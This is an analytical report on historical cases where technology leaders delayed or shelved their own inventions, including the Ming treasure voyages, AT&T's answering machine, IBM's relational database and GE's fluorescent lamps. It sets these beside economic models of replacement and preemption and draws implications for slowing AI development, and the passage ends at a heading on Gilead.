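# When technology leaders slowed the rollout of their own advantage: historical cases and what they imply for AI

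## What counts as a leader slowing its own advantage?

Firms, states and groups of scientists that are ahead in a technology sometimes decline to use all of their advantage. They delay a product, release it to only a few people, or shelve it. In the 1970s, for instance, the biologists who had learned to join DNA from different organisms were the people best placed to continue that research, but they organised a halt to part of it and then adopted guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

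Interest in such episodes has grown because of artificial intelligence (AI). Many people who build the most capable AI systems think those systems could be dangerous, but proposals that they slow down are often met with the reply that somebody less careful would overtake them. Earlier technology leaders faced similar choices. What happened to them is evidence only if they were actually leading and actually held back, and several of the best-known examples don't meet both conditions.

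A *leader* is the firm, state or group that has a working version of a technology before its rivals. Its *lead time* is how long the nearest rival would need to match what the leader already has. A company that has sold a product for ten years may have a lead time of only six months if a competitor's prototype is nearly ready.

Leaders hold back in different ways. *Shelving* means leaving a working technology unused or unsold. *Rationing* means releasing it only to chosen users, in small amounts or in a weaker form. A *moratorium* is a declared stop that the people declaring it intend to lift, such as the biologists' halt. A *renunciation* is a declared decision to give a technology up, with no planned end. A *defector* is an actor that goes ahead while others hold back, even if it never promised to wait, because a rival that made no promise can undo a leader's restraint just as thoroughly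 as one that breaks its word.

### Four conditions

A case counts as a leader slowing its own advantage if the actor had a working version of the technology, was ahead of its rivals, knew the technology was valuable, and left evidence of a decision to wait, such as an order, a letter, meeting minutes or a public statement.

These conditions rule out some episodes that look like restraint. In many of them, nobody saw what the technology was worth. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the start of that period. No one chose that delay. The flying shuttle, a device that speeds up hand weaving, is a more extreme case. It arrived in 1733, after some five thousand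 years of weaving, according to Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022).

Other projects stopped because they cost too much or did not work well enough. Maas's survey includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which were abandoned because of their price and worries about risk. A leader gives up very little by abandoning a machine that nobody can build at a bearable cost, so this case doesn't show what a leader loses by waiting.

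A government that forbids a technology to its subjects or rivals while continuing to use it is protecting its lead, so this also doesn't count as slowing its own advantage.

The four conditions do not specify a motive, so a monopolist that buries an invention to protect its profits can meet them as well as a scientist with a bad conscience. AI Impacts, the research group for which Grace wrote, uses a different definition in its collection of cases, the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. It defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a situation where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but passed it up because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. This definition is narrower because it excludes self-interest, but also wider because the actor need not be ahead of anyone or have built anything.

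A firm that passes up a benefit it could never have collected has not given up an advantage, so for a leader, "knew that the technology was valuable" has to mean valuable to the leader. This matters for the three cases that AI Impacts has investigated, which its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists as geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. But the same article gives as its biggest reason for doubt that it is unclear who would have received the gains. Vaccines two months earlier would have saved many lives in the COVID-19 pandemic, but it is unclear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned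 more from them.

### Why the historical record misleads

Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it. His long list of candidates includes radiological "death dust" weapons, weather control, a Soviet forerunner of the internet called OGAS, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states have undertaken or considered. He thinks even this list is too short, because people remember dangerous new weapons and failed treaties, but technologies that were never built get little mention in the historical record, if any. When people do come across an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that its owners would have pursued it if they had seen a chance. Maas mentioned a longer list of about 160 candidates on a discussion forum, but said many of them need much more analysis.

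The argument is plausible but limited, because if the missing cases left no trace, nobody knows how many there are or whether the people involved were holding back or giving up. Maas concedes that in some of his own cases the owners stopped because they judged the technology unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and that concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive only in "a few". He also expects restraint to be harder for AI than the history alone suggests.

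In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies for signs that a system had been withdrawn or cancelled. They found 143 entries and discarded 52 that involved no AI system or no real abandonment. The remaining 91 cases made up less than 5 percent of the database. In 85 percent of these cases, the organisation dropped the system only after deploying it. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91.

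A survey of practitioners produced 17 projects, 12 that organisations had abandoned and five that they had continued but respondents thought they should have dropped. Ethical concerns figured in three, trouble during development, such as poor data or weak performance, in 14, and shortages of money, skill or time in nine. The sample was small and made up of volunteers, and the projects were mostly ordinary business software, far from giving anyone a decisive advantage. Still, the results differ greatly from the public record. Someone who relied on that record would miss most of the quiet cancellations and attribute far too many of the rest to ethical concerns.

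Announced stops are also unreliable because they often turn out to be partial. Chappidi and Singh give the example of Uber, which suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh.

The record therefore understates restraint in some cases and overstates it in others. The early electric car, another of Maas's examples, is disputed. Maas says electric cars held an equal share of the American market in the 1900s, then declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, found this deeply implausible. He argued that batteries could not compete with the combustion engine until very recently, and that their energy density had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. He asked how many of the other cases were also just technologies that had lost for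 good technical, economic or military reasons.

Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, modelled how American manufacturers chose between petrol, steam and electricity, using a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models. They report in Scientific American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles* that electric cars cost more, but not relative to their performance, and averaged about 90 miles on a charge in the 1910s. But they lacked electricity outside the cities, and by the time the grid reached most households, the industry had long since settled on petrol. In their simulations, grids that spread 15 or 20 years earlier would have tipped the balance towards electric cars, above all in metropolitan areas. Bakker (2021), in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, gives the possible electric share as 68 to 79 percent if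 grids had spread 20 years earlier, though I would be wary of such an exact figure for a hypothetical.

Their finding undercuts both accounts. The early electric car was a reasonable product for its price, so the objection is too simple, and masculinity is not needed to explain the car's decline. The decline wasn't a case of restraint either, because the makers were trying to sell cars and nobody with a lead decided to wait.

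Grace argues that societies slow valuable technologies all the time out of caution, even though people treat technology as a path the world is bound to follow and so think slowing any part of it is futile and extreme. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, despite having no explicit agreement to hold back. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds the example of American nuclear power, where construction of new plants stalled for more than four decades after 1978 while the rest of the economy kept developing. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than most people think.

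Grace's list is a convincing answer to the claim that every valuable technology is inevitable, but it is less useful to a leader with rivals. In most of her examples, a regulator, an ethics board or public opinion held back everyone in a country at once, so no firm's caution let a competitor profit. The biologists of the 1970s are an exception, so they are a better precedent than the strep vaccine. Grace also acknowledges that some of the weapons on her list may not be useful.

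### Two popular examples

Between 1405 and 1433, China's Ming court sent seven large fleets under the admiral Zheng He through the South China Sea and the Indian Ocean, some as far as Arabia and East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages, and officials had the ocean-going ships broken up or converted. Popular accounts often present this as the classic example of a power that threw away its lead.

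Historians most often attribute the end of Zheng He's voyages to their enormous cost. Others point to ideology, or to the need to defend the northern border against the Mongols. Siu (2023), in *The Cessation of Zheng He's Voyages and the Beginning of Private Sailings*, argues instead that the emperor used the voyages in a struggle with his own bureaucrats over money in the central treasuries they shared. The Yongle emperor, who launched the voyages, let the palace eunuchs who commanded them draw money and goods directly from the treasuries, and he kept the trade income under eunuch control. The bureaucrats had to find the funds and saw almost none of the returns. On Siu's reading, the voyages brought in positive revenue but were a pure loss for the officials who funded them, and set a precedent for shutting those officials out of the budget altogether.

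The timing of the Ming treasure voyages fits a power struggle between emperors and their officials. When lightning burned down new palace halls in 1421 and the emperor invited criticism, officials attacked the voyages and he suspended them. He resumed them in 1424 but died the same year, and his successor, who owed the throne to the bureaucrats, cancelled them at once. The next emperor sent out the seventh fleet after the death of the minister who had most strongly opposed it. In 1435 an eight-year-old inherited the throne, and the officials who governed in his name dissolved the naval offices, audited the palace and, in 1436, limited the emperor to a fixed income.

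The Ming had a working fleet that no other power in those waters could match, and there is plenty of evidence that they decided to stop the voyages. But the case lacks a decision-maker who valued the advantage and chose to postpone using it. The emperors who valued the fleet kept sending it out, and the officials who ended the voyages saw a drain on their treasury and a threat to their own power. The officials were not weighing a rival's progress either, since Vasco da Gama did not reach India until 1498. The older explanations, cost and the Mongol threat, do not make this a case of a leader slowing its own advantage. If cost ended the voyages, they belong with the nuclear aircraft, and if the Mongols did, the court moved its resources to a more urgent danger. The ban on private sailing that accompanied the voyages was not restraint either. Siu argues that Yongle enforced it strictly partly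 because it protected the court's monopoly on overseas trade.

The other example comes from Maas's list. Edward Teller, a physicist central to the American hydrogen bomb, planned a 10-gigaton weapon, with about 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, but it was never built. The United States was a leader in nuclear weapons, but it had no such bomb to withhold, so the case fails the first condition. It may also fail the third, because a state that can already destroy any city gains little from a device that could destroy a continent. Declining to build something may be wise, but it usually involves less sacrifice and risk than shelving something that works, because the builder gives up only a hope of success and rivals have no finished weapon to copy.

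Most of the abandoned nuclear programmes on the same list fall short for another reason: the states that gave them up were behind others in the technology. The Tokugawa shogunate's 250-year firearms ban is a stronger candidate, because Japan had working guns.

Three questions remain about each case that meets the four conditions. Did the leader wait for profit, out of fear of the technology, or because someone inside the organisation objected? Did the restraint hold, both inside the organisation and among rivals who had made no promise? What ended the restraint, if it has ended?

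## When does waiting pay for the firm in front?

A leader may hold back a technology because waiting earns it more money. Economists have studied this motive since the 1960s, and they conclude that whether waiting pays depends mostly on whether anyone else could bring out the technology in the meantime.

In a hypothetical market, buyers take fewer units as the price rises, following P = 100 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold in a year. A unit costs 60 to make with the old process, and an invention cuts that cost to 40.

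### A secure monopolist is in no hurry

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) compares what such an invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor who supplies a competitive industry. With the old process, the monopolist does best by selling 20 units at 80, which earns 20 × 20 = 400 a year. With the new one, it sells 30 units at 70 and earns 30 × 30 = 900, so the invention adds 500 a year.

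Suppose that many firms compete to sell the product at its cost of 60, and an outsider owns the invention. The outsider would like a price of 70, but the sellers can always go back to the old process, so the price cannot rise above 60. The outsider therefore charges a royalty of 20 on each of the 40 units sold and earns 800. The monopolist gains less from the same invention because part of its new profit only replaces profit it was already making. Economists after Arrow call this the *replacement effect*. *Captured Innovation* (Showalter and Edelson, 2025) recounts that IBM's president, Thomas Watson Jr., complained of something similar after a new computer made nearly all of the company's installed machines obsolete.

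The less a firm gains from the new process, the longer it should wait to install it. Suppose installation costs 10,000 today, the price falls by about 10 percent a year, and firms can earn 10 percent interest on their money. Waiting a year then saves about a fifth of the price, so a firm should install once the price has fallen to five times its yearly gain. The outsider, who gains 800 a year, installs in year 9 at a price of 4,000, while the monopolist, who gains 500 a year, waits until year 14, when the price reaches 2,500.

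Arrow showed that the monopolist's shortfall grows with the size of the invention but never exceeds its old profit, which is 400 here. If the invention cut the unit cost to 10, the outsider would earn 2,025 a year and the monopolist would gain 1,625, a proportionally much smaller shortfall. Its old profit therefore gives a monopolist little reason to hold back a very large invention.

The argument also applies only in a narrow setting. Arrow assumed that only the monopolist could invent, and he treated a temporary monopoly that newcomers could overtake with their own inventions as closer to competition. His argument also concerns cheaper ways of making an existing product. For new products, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that the ranking can reverse. In its model, a monopolist that would sell both the old and the new product has more to gain than a newcomer competing against the old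 one, provided the new product is better.

### What a possible entrant changes

In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped the assumption that the established firm's position is secure. Suppose that an entrant could obtain the only patent on the new process, leaving the established firm, or incumbent, with the old one. Economists often assume Cournot competition between two such firms, in which each chooses how much to produce given the other's output, and the price adjusts until everything sells. Under that assumption, the price settles at about 67, the entrant earns 711 and the incumbent earns 44.

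| Who has what | Incumbent's yearly profit | Entrant's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent alone, old process (cost 60) | 400 | 0 |
| Incumbent alone, new process (cost 40) | 900 | 0 |
| Entrant has the new process | 44 | 711 |
| Entrant has a different process, also at cost 60 | 178 | 178 |

The incumbent now earns 900 if it gets the patent and 44 if the entrant does, so the patent is worth 856 to the incumbent and only 711 to the entrant. One seller makes more money than two rivals make together, because competition passes some of the profit to buyers. The incumbent therefore has good reason to get the patent first so that the entrant cannot, which is called *preemption*.

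A firm that acquires a technology to preempt a rival may never use it. For example, an invention might have a unit cost of 60, the same as the incumbent's existing process. An entrant that owned it would earn 178 and cut the incumbent's profit from 400 to 178. Keeping the invention from the entrant is therefore worth 222 to the incumbent, but using it would not lower the incumbent's costs. A patent that a firm holds unused to keep others out is called a *sleeping patent*.

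An incumbent may also buy and shelve a better technology if it is expensive to run. Suppose that the process with a unit cost of 40 also needs machinery that costs 600 a year. The incumbent would make a profit of 300 with the process, less than the 400 it already makes, so it would not use it. An entrant would use it and make 111. But the entrant's arrival would reduce the incumbent's profit by 356 a year, so the incumbent would outbid the entrant for the patent and leave it unused.

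Gilbert and Newbery argued that even a monopolist that is bad at research could outspend more efficient rivals in the race for a patent. In *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, Salant (1982) objected that this result assumes nobody can sell the patent afterwards. If firms can trade patents, the more efficient entrant wins the race. The incumbent can still end up with the patent, because in the original example both firms would gain if the entrant sold it to the incumbent at any price between 711 and 856 a year.

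Jennifer Reinganum's 1983 reply is more damaging. Gilbert and Newbery treated invention like an auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win. In real research, spending more only makes an early success more likely. Until somebody succeeds, the incumbent keeps collecting 400 a year while the entrant earns nothing, so the incumbent's own research hastens the end of that income.

This matters most for an invention that would take over the whole market. If the unit cost fell to 10, the winner would charge 55, and nobody could survive using the old process at a unit cost of 60. The incumbent and the entrant would then be competing for the same profit of 2,025 a year. The incumbent would no longer value winning more than the entrant does, but it would keep earning its old profits until the invention arrived, so it would invest less. For smaller improvements, either firm may invest more.

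Firms seldom leave a patent unused only to block rivals. *Win, lose or draw?* (Walsh, Lee and Jung, 2016) reports a survey of American inventors about patents that their employers had sought in the United States, Europe and Japan. Four to seven years after the applications, 45 percent of the patents were unused. Firms had left 17 percent of all the patents unused at least partly to block rivals, and 3 percent only for that reason. Far more often, the firm was still exploring what the invention could do, or the market had moved on. The paper also cites an AT&T audit of more than 9,000 patents from the 1930s, in which about 70 percent of the unused ones had failed.

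Many of the patents in the 17 percent figure had also failed technically or commercially, so the figure doesn't measure how many good inventions firms suppressed. A blocking patent also often protects a product that is already on sale. In the 1940s, for example, du Pont patented more than 200 substitutes for nylon to protect nylon. The sample probably understates blocking, though, because firms pay for patents in three regions mainly when an invention looks valuable. Among the unused patents, blocking was a motive for 45 percent in slow-moving industries and 34 percent in fast-moving ones. This difference makes sense because there is little value in protecting a product that will soon be obsolete.

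### How fear of being second uses up the gain from waiting

Often no patent applies, and several firms can adopt the same technology when they like. Reinganum's earlier paper, *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), describes a trade-off in which adoption gets cheaper with time, but a firm that waits gives up profit, especially if its rival adopts first. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied what happens when each firm can see whether the other has adopted.

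Take two firms that could enter a market nobody serves yet. Both can install the process with a unit cost of 40, at the same falling price as before. One firm alone would earn 900 a year, and two would earn 400 each. This follows the simple version of the game in Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, and the reasoning runs backwards from the end:

1. Once one firm has entered, the other can expect only 400 a year. It waits until installation costs 2,000, in year 16. Discounted at 10 percent a year, its position is worth 400 in today's money.
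2. A firm that was certain to go first would wait until installation costs 4,500, in year 8. It would then have the market to itself for eight years, and its position would be worth 1,025 today.
3. Both firms prefer 1,025 to 400, so each plans to move just before year 8. Each expects the other to do the same and plans to move earlier still.
4. This stops when going first is worth no more than going second. That happens between years 3 and 4, when installation still costs 7,000 and the leader's position is also worth 400.

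The first firm installs more than four years earlier than would be best for it, and the extra cost wipes out the advantage of going first. This can happen even when neither firm is reckless, because each only has to believe that the other would take the lead if it could. Models of a race to build advanced AI assume a similar fear.

Fudenberg and Tirole also found an exception when going first brings little extra profit: both firms may wait and adopt together at a late date, without any agreement. Suppose the two firms already share the old market, earning 178 a year each, and the invention cuts the unit cost only from 60 to 50. If they wait until year 30 and install together, each gains 25 in today's money. Jumping ahead would gain at most 15, so neither does. If the invention instead cuts the cost to 40, waiting together is worth 123 but jumping ahead is worth up to 158, so the firms no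 longer wait. Firms can wait for each other much more easily when the improvement is modest than when it decides who gets most of the market.

When three or more firms compete, several may launch at once. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that if competition to be second is strong enough, the first firm would have the market to itself so briefly that no firm will spend extra to launch first. A burst of launches therefore doesn't prove that the firms copied or learned from one another.

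### Which force was stronger in disk drives

The replacement effect slows an incumbent's innovation while preemption speeds it up, and we cannot tell from theory alone which effect is stronger. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured both among makers of hard disk drives from 1981 to 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Across the industry's successive changes in drive size, only about half of the incumbents ever made the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

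Nobody can observe directly why a firm waited, so Igami built a model of the industry and fitted it to what the firms did. Igami (2013), a working version with the same title, describes the method. Igami first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers switched between old and new drives, and so how much a new drive would reduce sales of old ones. From this Igami worked out production costs and the profit each kind of firm would make with any number of competitors. Igami then estimated the one-off adoption costs that best explained which firms entered, switched, stayed or left each year, assuming that firms looked ahead and anticipated their rivals' moves.

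In the fitted model, the share of newcomers that had adopted the small drive averaged 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of incumbents over the first half of the period. Igami then removed one motive at a time. When he split each incumbent into two separate firms, so that the one developing small drives no longer cared about sales of large ones, the gap fell to 5.3 points. When firms ignored their influence on their rivals, it rose to 16.5. In the published version, Igami attributes at least 57 percent of the gap to the replacement effect, which outweighed a strong preemption motive.

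Incumbents lagged even though adopting the new drive cost them less than half what it cost newcomers. That comparison overstates the incumbents' advantage in innovation, because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry, and Igami allows that newcomers may have been better at the innovation itself. The opportunity to adopt can also close suddenly. In the model, an incumbent's chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37 percent in 1988, then dropped to 1 percent. By then about a dozen firms were making the small drives, and joining them was no longer profitable.

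Igami's results depend heavily on a model that assumes firms foresaw demand and costs perfectly, and the working version gives no standard errors for the adoption costs. The drive makers led in sales of the old product but had no exclusive hold on the new one, so they are not leaders in this report's sense. Still, the study is good evidence that profitable firms delay for the reason Arrow gave, even when they have close rivals and risk going out of business by waiting.

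### Waiting to find out

The firms in the worked example knew what the invention would do. When a firm doesn't know, waiting also gives it time to learn. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel analysed this in 1986 for a single firm facing an investment it cannot undo. The benefit of keeping the decision open is called *option value*.

Suppose the monopolist thinks the new process has an even chance of cutting its unit cost to 40 and otherwise does nothing. Installation costs 2,000, and a year of testing would show whether the process works. If it works, it brings a gain of 500 a year forever, which is worth 5,000 at 10 percent interest. Installing now therefore brings an average gain of 2,500 for a cost of 2,000, so it is worth 500. If the firm waits a year and installs only if the process works, it has an even chance of netting 3,000 in one year's time, which is worth 1,364 today. Waiting is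 better, even though it delays a working process by a year.

Waiting also risks losing the process to a rival. If an entrant secured it during the test year, the monopolist's profit would fall from 400 to 44 a year. With these numbers, waiting is better only if the chance of losing a working process to a rival is below about 29 percent. A leader two years ahead of its nearest rival can take the year to test, but the risk may be too high for one that is only six months ahead.

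The same reasoning applies to testing whether a product is dangerous, but only for damage the firm would have to pay for. The firm's calculation leaves out harm to other people unless customers, courts or regulators make that harm expensive for the firm.

Going second can also have advantages. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages* notes that the usual prediction that rivals invest too soon assumes both firms pay the same cost to enter. Followers often pay less or use a more efficient technology. The ulcer drug Zantac is a well-known successful second mover. A leader has less reason to hurry if it expects to pay for lessons that its rivals will then use for free.

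*Disruptive Timing*, a theoretical paper in *Management Science*, examines when an incumbent should switch to a technology a newcomer is already selling. If general progress improves the new technology faster than the incumbent can improve its old one, the incumbent can let the newcomer take some of its customers, switch later and share the market. It remains behind, however, because the newcomer has had longer to learn. If general progress is slower, the incumbent should switch at once or never, because each year of experience with the old product makes it more costly to abandon. A newcomer that understands this may postpone its own launch until the incumbent has too much to lose by switching.

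## Why did dominant firms shelve their own inventions?

Igami had to infer from a model why disk-drive makers were slow to adopt smaller drives. For a few other inventions, letters, memos and court records show why people inside a dominant firm decided to wait.

Showalter and Edelson argue that dominant firms that shelve their own inventions follow a pattern, which they call "Captured Innovation". The firm invents something important and keeps it off the market until antitrust enforcers or a new competitor force it to act. It then ties the invention to the product it already sells, even if the invention would be more useful on its own. Their cases are AT&T, IBM and Google, which was slow to release its language models. Electric lamps and an HIV drug provide two further tests. In all of these cases, cost, unfinished technology or regulation might also explain the delay.

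### AT&T's answering machine

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T and its regional Bell companies had a near-monopoly on American telephone service. Around 1930, AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, gave the engineer Clarence Hickman a telegraphone, a device that the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen had built in 1898 to record sound magnetically on wire. *Clarence Hickman #2* (Brady, 1999) reproduces a letter in which Hickman recalled that the wire had to run at about six feet per second. He switched to thin steel tape and got much better recordings at about nine inches per second.

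For six months in 1934, callers to Bell Labs heard a recorded greeting and could leave a message. AT&T took another 17 years to offer the technology to its customers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, which draws on the historian Mark Clark's work.

AT&T's executives worried that people would say less on the telephone if a machine might be recording them. One wrote in 1930 that this suspicion "would greatly restrict the use of the telephone". Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* describes executives greeting their own engineers' machine "with horror". The American Telegraphone Company, which had failed to sell Poulsen's recorder in the United States, claimed that AT&T stood to lose up to a third of its business because callers would stop using the telephone for corrupt deals and secret affairs. The company had a grievance, so its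 figure is poor evidence of what AT&T expected to lose.

This differs from Arrow's replacement effect, because an answering machine doesn't replace telephone service. The executives thought it would make the service less attractive. They were probably wrong, since the machine turns a failed call into a completed one. Recording History's *Expanding Use of the Answering Machine in the 1950s* reports that some regional Bell companies ignored AT&T's instructions, rented machines to customers and found it good business.

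AT&T could make this mistake without losing customers because they had nowhere else to go. Its tariffs, the terms of service it filed with regulators, prohibited them from attaching other companies' equipment to its lines. Other firms had sold phonograph-based answering machines since the early 1920s, but AT&T's opposition confined them to large firms' private telephone systems, according to *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* (1995). Recording History's *From Switzerland* notes that offices and telephone companies in Europe could buy the Ipsophon, a Swiss answering machine, from 1936. It used steel tape, as the Bell Labs machine did. That year, AT&T began forwarding its customers' calls to live operators at private answering services, which were reliable but expensive.

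Magnetic recording also had problems of its own. The American Telegraphone Company sold no more than about 170 of its wire recorders, and *Crossed Wires and Missing Connections* attributes the telegraphone's failure mainly to bad management, the inventors' focus on the telephone and Denmark's position outside the main centers of technology. Clark (1993) likewise blames social and economic factors for the slow growth of American magnetic recording. The Ipsophon was also too elaborate for a private home. AT&T deprived offices of an answering machine in the 1930s, but households probably would not have had one anyway.

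Regulators and rival manufacturers ended the delay. In 1947 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated AT&T, required a warning tone on recorded calls (Roberts 1983, *Telephone Recording Inquiry*). The tone eased much of the worry about secret recording. In 1949 two manufacturers complained to the FCC that AT&T's tariffs kept their answering machines off the network, according to *History of Computer Communications*.

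The FCC then overrode AT&T's restrictions on long-distance lines. AT&T complied but urged its local companies to keep their own rules strict, according to Recording History's *Answering Machines and the U.S. Telephone Companies after 1945*. In a 1951 case before the California Public Utilities Commission, Pacific Telephone was still arguing that a rival device, the Tele-Magnet, would impair its service and violated its tariff. Accounts of when Americans could first get a magnetic answering machine range from 1949 to 1953, which is 15 to 19 years after the Bell Labs trial.

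### AT&T and data networks

AT&T rationed the modem, a device that lets computers exchange data over telephone lines, but did not shelve it. Bell Labs engineers built modems for an air defence system in 1958, and AT&T put one on the market in 1959. But it did not let customers connect another company's modem until 1968, when the FCC ruled against its ban on outside equipment. AT&T then required those customers to rent a "protective device" from it, and they could not plug rival modems directly into the network until 1977.

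AT&T was slow to adopt packet switching, which breaks data into small pieces so that many users can share a line. AT&T rented whole circuits and charged for the time, so sharing threatened its revenue. In 1971 the US government offered to let it manage ARPANET, the packet-switched research network that later grew into the internet. AT&T declined, saying the network did not fit its business strategy. It also prohibited customers from sharing leased lines, which prevented ARPANET from serving outsiders. The FCC made AT&T relax that rule in 1974, and a commercial network called Telenet soon opened.

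Showalter and Edelson count AT&T's refusal of ARPANET as captured innovation, but AT&T had little reason to think it was turning down something valuable. ARPANET had nine sites in 1970 and only 57 in 1975. AT&T also hadn't invented packet switching, so it was rejecting someone else's idea. Its rule against sharing lines is better evidence for their argument, because the rule stopped others from finding out how valuable the idea was.

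In 1978, AT&T applied to run its own packet-switched network. The network opened in 1982 as Net 1000, and it also let customers store data and run programs on computers inside it. AT&T hoped the underlying design would eventually replace the whole Bell network. Most businesses only wanted a cheap, standard way to connect the computers they already owned. Net 1000 didn't offer one, broke down often and cost several times as much as Telenet. AT&T stopped accepting new connections in 1984 and closed the system in 1986, after spending about $1 billion.

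AT&T spent $1 billion on its new network, Net 1000, so the company wasn't withholding it. Net 1000 fits the other half of the thesis better, because AT&T designed it as a complete service under its own control, as it had always designed the telephone system.

Regulation also explains some of AT&T's reluctance. A 1956 antitrust settlement confined the company to regulated communications and kept it out of the computer business. AT&T could not be sure that the law would let it sell a service that mixed communication with computing, and this uncertainty caused some of the delay. The judge who approved AT&T's breakup in 1982 expected the new terms to let it compete in computing, and they helped end the delay.

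### IBM after System/360

In 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. It made IBM's older machines obsolete but was a huge success, and the company's yearly earnings rose from $431 million in 1964 to $934 million in 1969. Even so, Thomas Watson Jr. ruled that IBM must never again announce a technology that would take up more than 25 percent of its production.

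Showalter and Edelson read this rule as a retreat from disruptive innovation. Watson did worry about losing revenue from installed machines, which mattered a great deal because IBM leased most of its computers and customers could return them. But he also worried about staking so much of IBM's production on an untried technology, and a firm with no monopoly to protect might adopt the same rule after such a gamble.

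IBM did not follow the rule for long, either. In 1971 it began Future Systems, a project to replace its whole line of computers, and abandoned it in 1975 after years of technical trouble. Showalter and Edelson also write that IBM largely gave up significant software development for nearly a decade after System/360. That claim is hard to reconcile with IBM's database system IMS, from the late 1960s, or with VM/370, which from 1972 let one computer behave like many.

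The relational database is a stronger example. In IBM's IMS database, records formed a hierarchy, and programmers had to specify the path to each piece of data. In 1970, Edgar Codd, a researcher at IBM, proposed storing data in simple tables. Users would describe the data they wanted, and the software would find the path to it. IBM did not sell a product based on this idea until 1981, and a common explanation is that it was protecting its income from IMS.

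For much of that time IBM had no relational database to sell. Many specialists doubted that software could choose a path to the data as efficiently as a skilled programmer, and IBM funded a research project, System R, to find out. In *A History and Evaluation of System R* (1981), Donald Chamberlin and colleagues describe a single-user prototype in 1974 and 1975, a full multi-user system in 1976 and 1977, and trials at IBM and customer sites in 1978 and 1979. IBM could not have shelved a working relational database before about 1977, seven years after Codd's paper.

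IBM also let its researchers publish what they had learned, including the design of the query language that became SQL. In 1977, Larry Ellison and two partners founded the company that became Oracle. They built a database from the published descriptions and began selling it in 1979. IBM followed in 1981 with SQL/DS, for its smaller mainframes, but didn't announce DB2, for the large mainframes that ran IMS, until 1983.

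IBM's relational database came last to the market where IMS earned the most, which fits the replacement effect. Engineering could also explain the order, because banks and airlines ran their most demanding work on large mainframes, and early relational systems were slower than IMS at handling large numbers of routine transactions. IBM's commercial delay was at most four to six years from the completion of System R, or two to four years from Oracle's launch. The eleven to thirteen years between Codd's paper and IBM's releases include the time it took to make the idea work.

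### Efficient lamps and the companies that sold electricity

In April 1938, General Electric (GE) and Westinghouse began selling fluorescent lamps, which gave two to three times as much light per watt as ordinary bulbs. This alarmed the electric utilities, because more efficient lamps could reduce their electricity sales. GE had good reason to keep the utilities happy, because they promoted its bulbs and bought its generators.

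Wiebe Bijker describes the marketing of fluorescent lamps in *Of Bicycles, Bakelites, and Bulbs* (1995), using company letters that a Senate investigation made public in 1942. The manufacturers at first presented the lamps mainly as coloured lighting for decoration. In April 1939 they met representatives of the utilities at Nela Park, GE's lamp headquarters in Cleveland. The two sides agreed to promote the lamps as a source of much brighter light, and not as a way to get the same light from less electricity, which was their main advantage.

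Hygrade Sylvania, a much smaller manufacturer, had no such arrangement with the utilities. According to Bijker's account and the antitrust record, GE had roughly 60 percent of American sales of ordinary bulbs in the late 1930s, Westinghouse about 20 percent and Hygrade about 5 percent. Hygrade made those bulbs under a GE licence that capped its sales at a fixed percentage of GE's, so it could not grow by selling more of them. It developed fluorescent lamps under its own patents, promoted their efficiency and soon had about 20 percent of the fluorescent market. GE responded in 1940 by suing it for patent infringement.

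The utilities had one sound technical objection. Early fluorescent fixtures drew more current than their metered energy use reflected, so utilities needed larger cables and transformers but couldn't charge for them. Manufacturers could correct this by adding a capacitor to the fixture, so the problem did not justify hiding the savings from customers.

Whatever the two sides agreed at Nela Park did not hold sales back for long. Americans bought about 200,000 fluorescent lamps in 1938, 1.6 million in 1939, 7 million in 1940 and 21 million in 1941. By then, war factories needed bright light, and the power shortage made efficient lamps more attractive. Competition and wartime demand had largely overcome any restraint on sales by the time the Justice Department sued GE, Westinghouse and others over fluorescent lamps in December 1942. The department then postponed the case because of the war.

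### Gilead's second HIV drug

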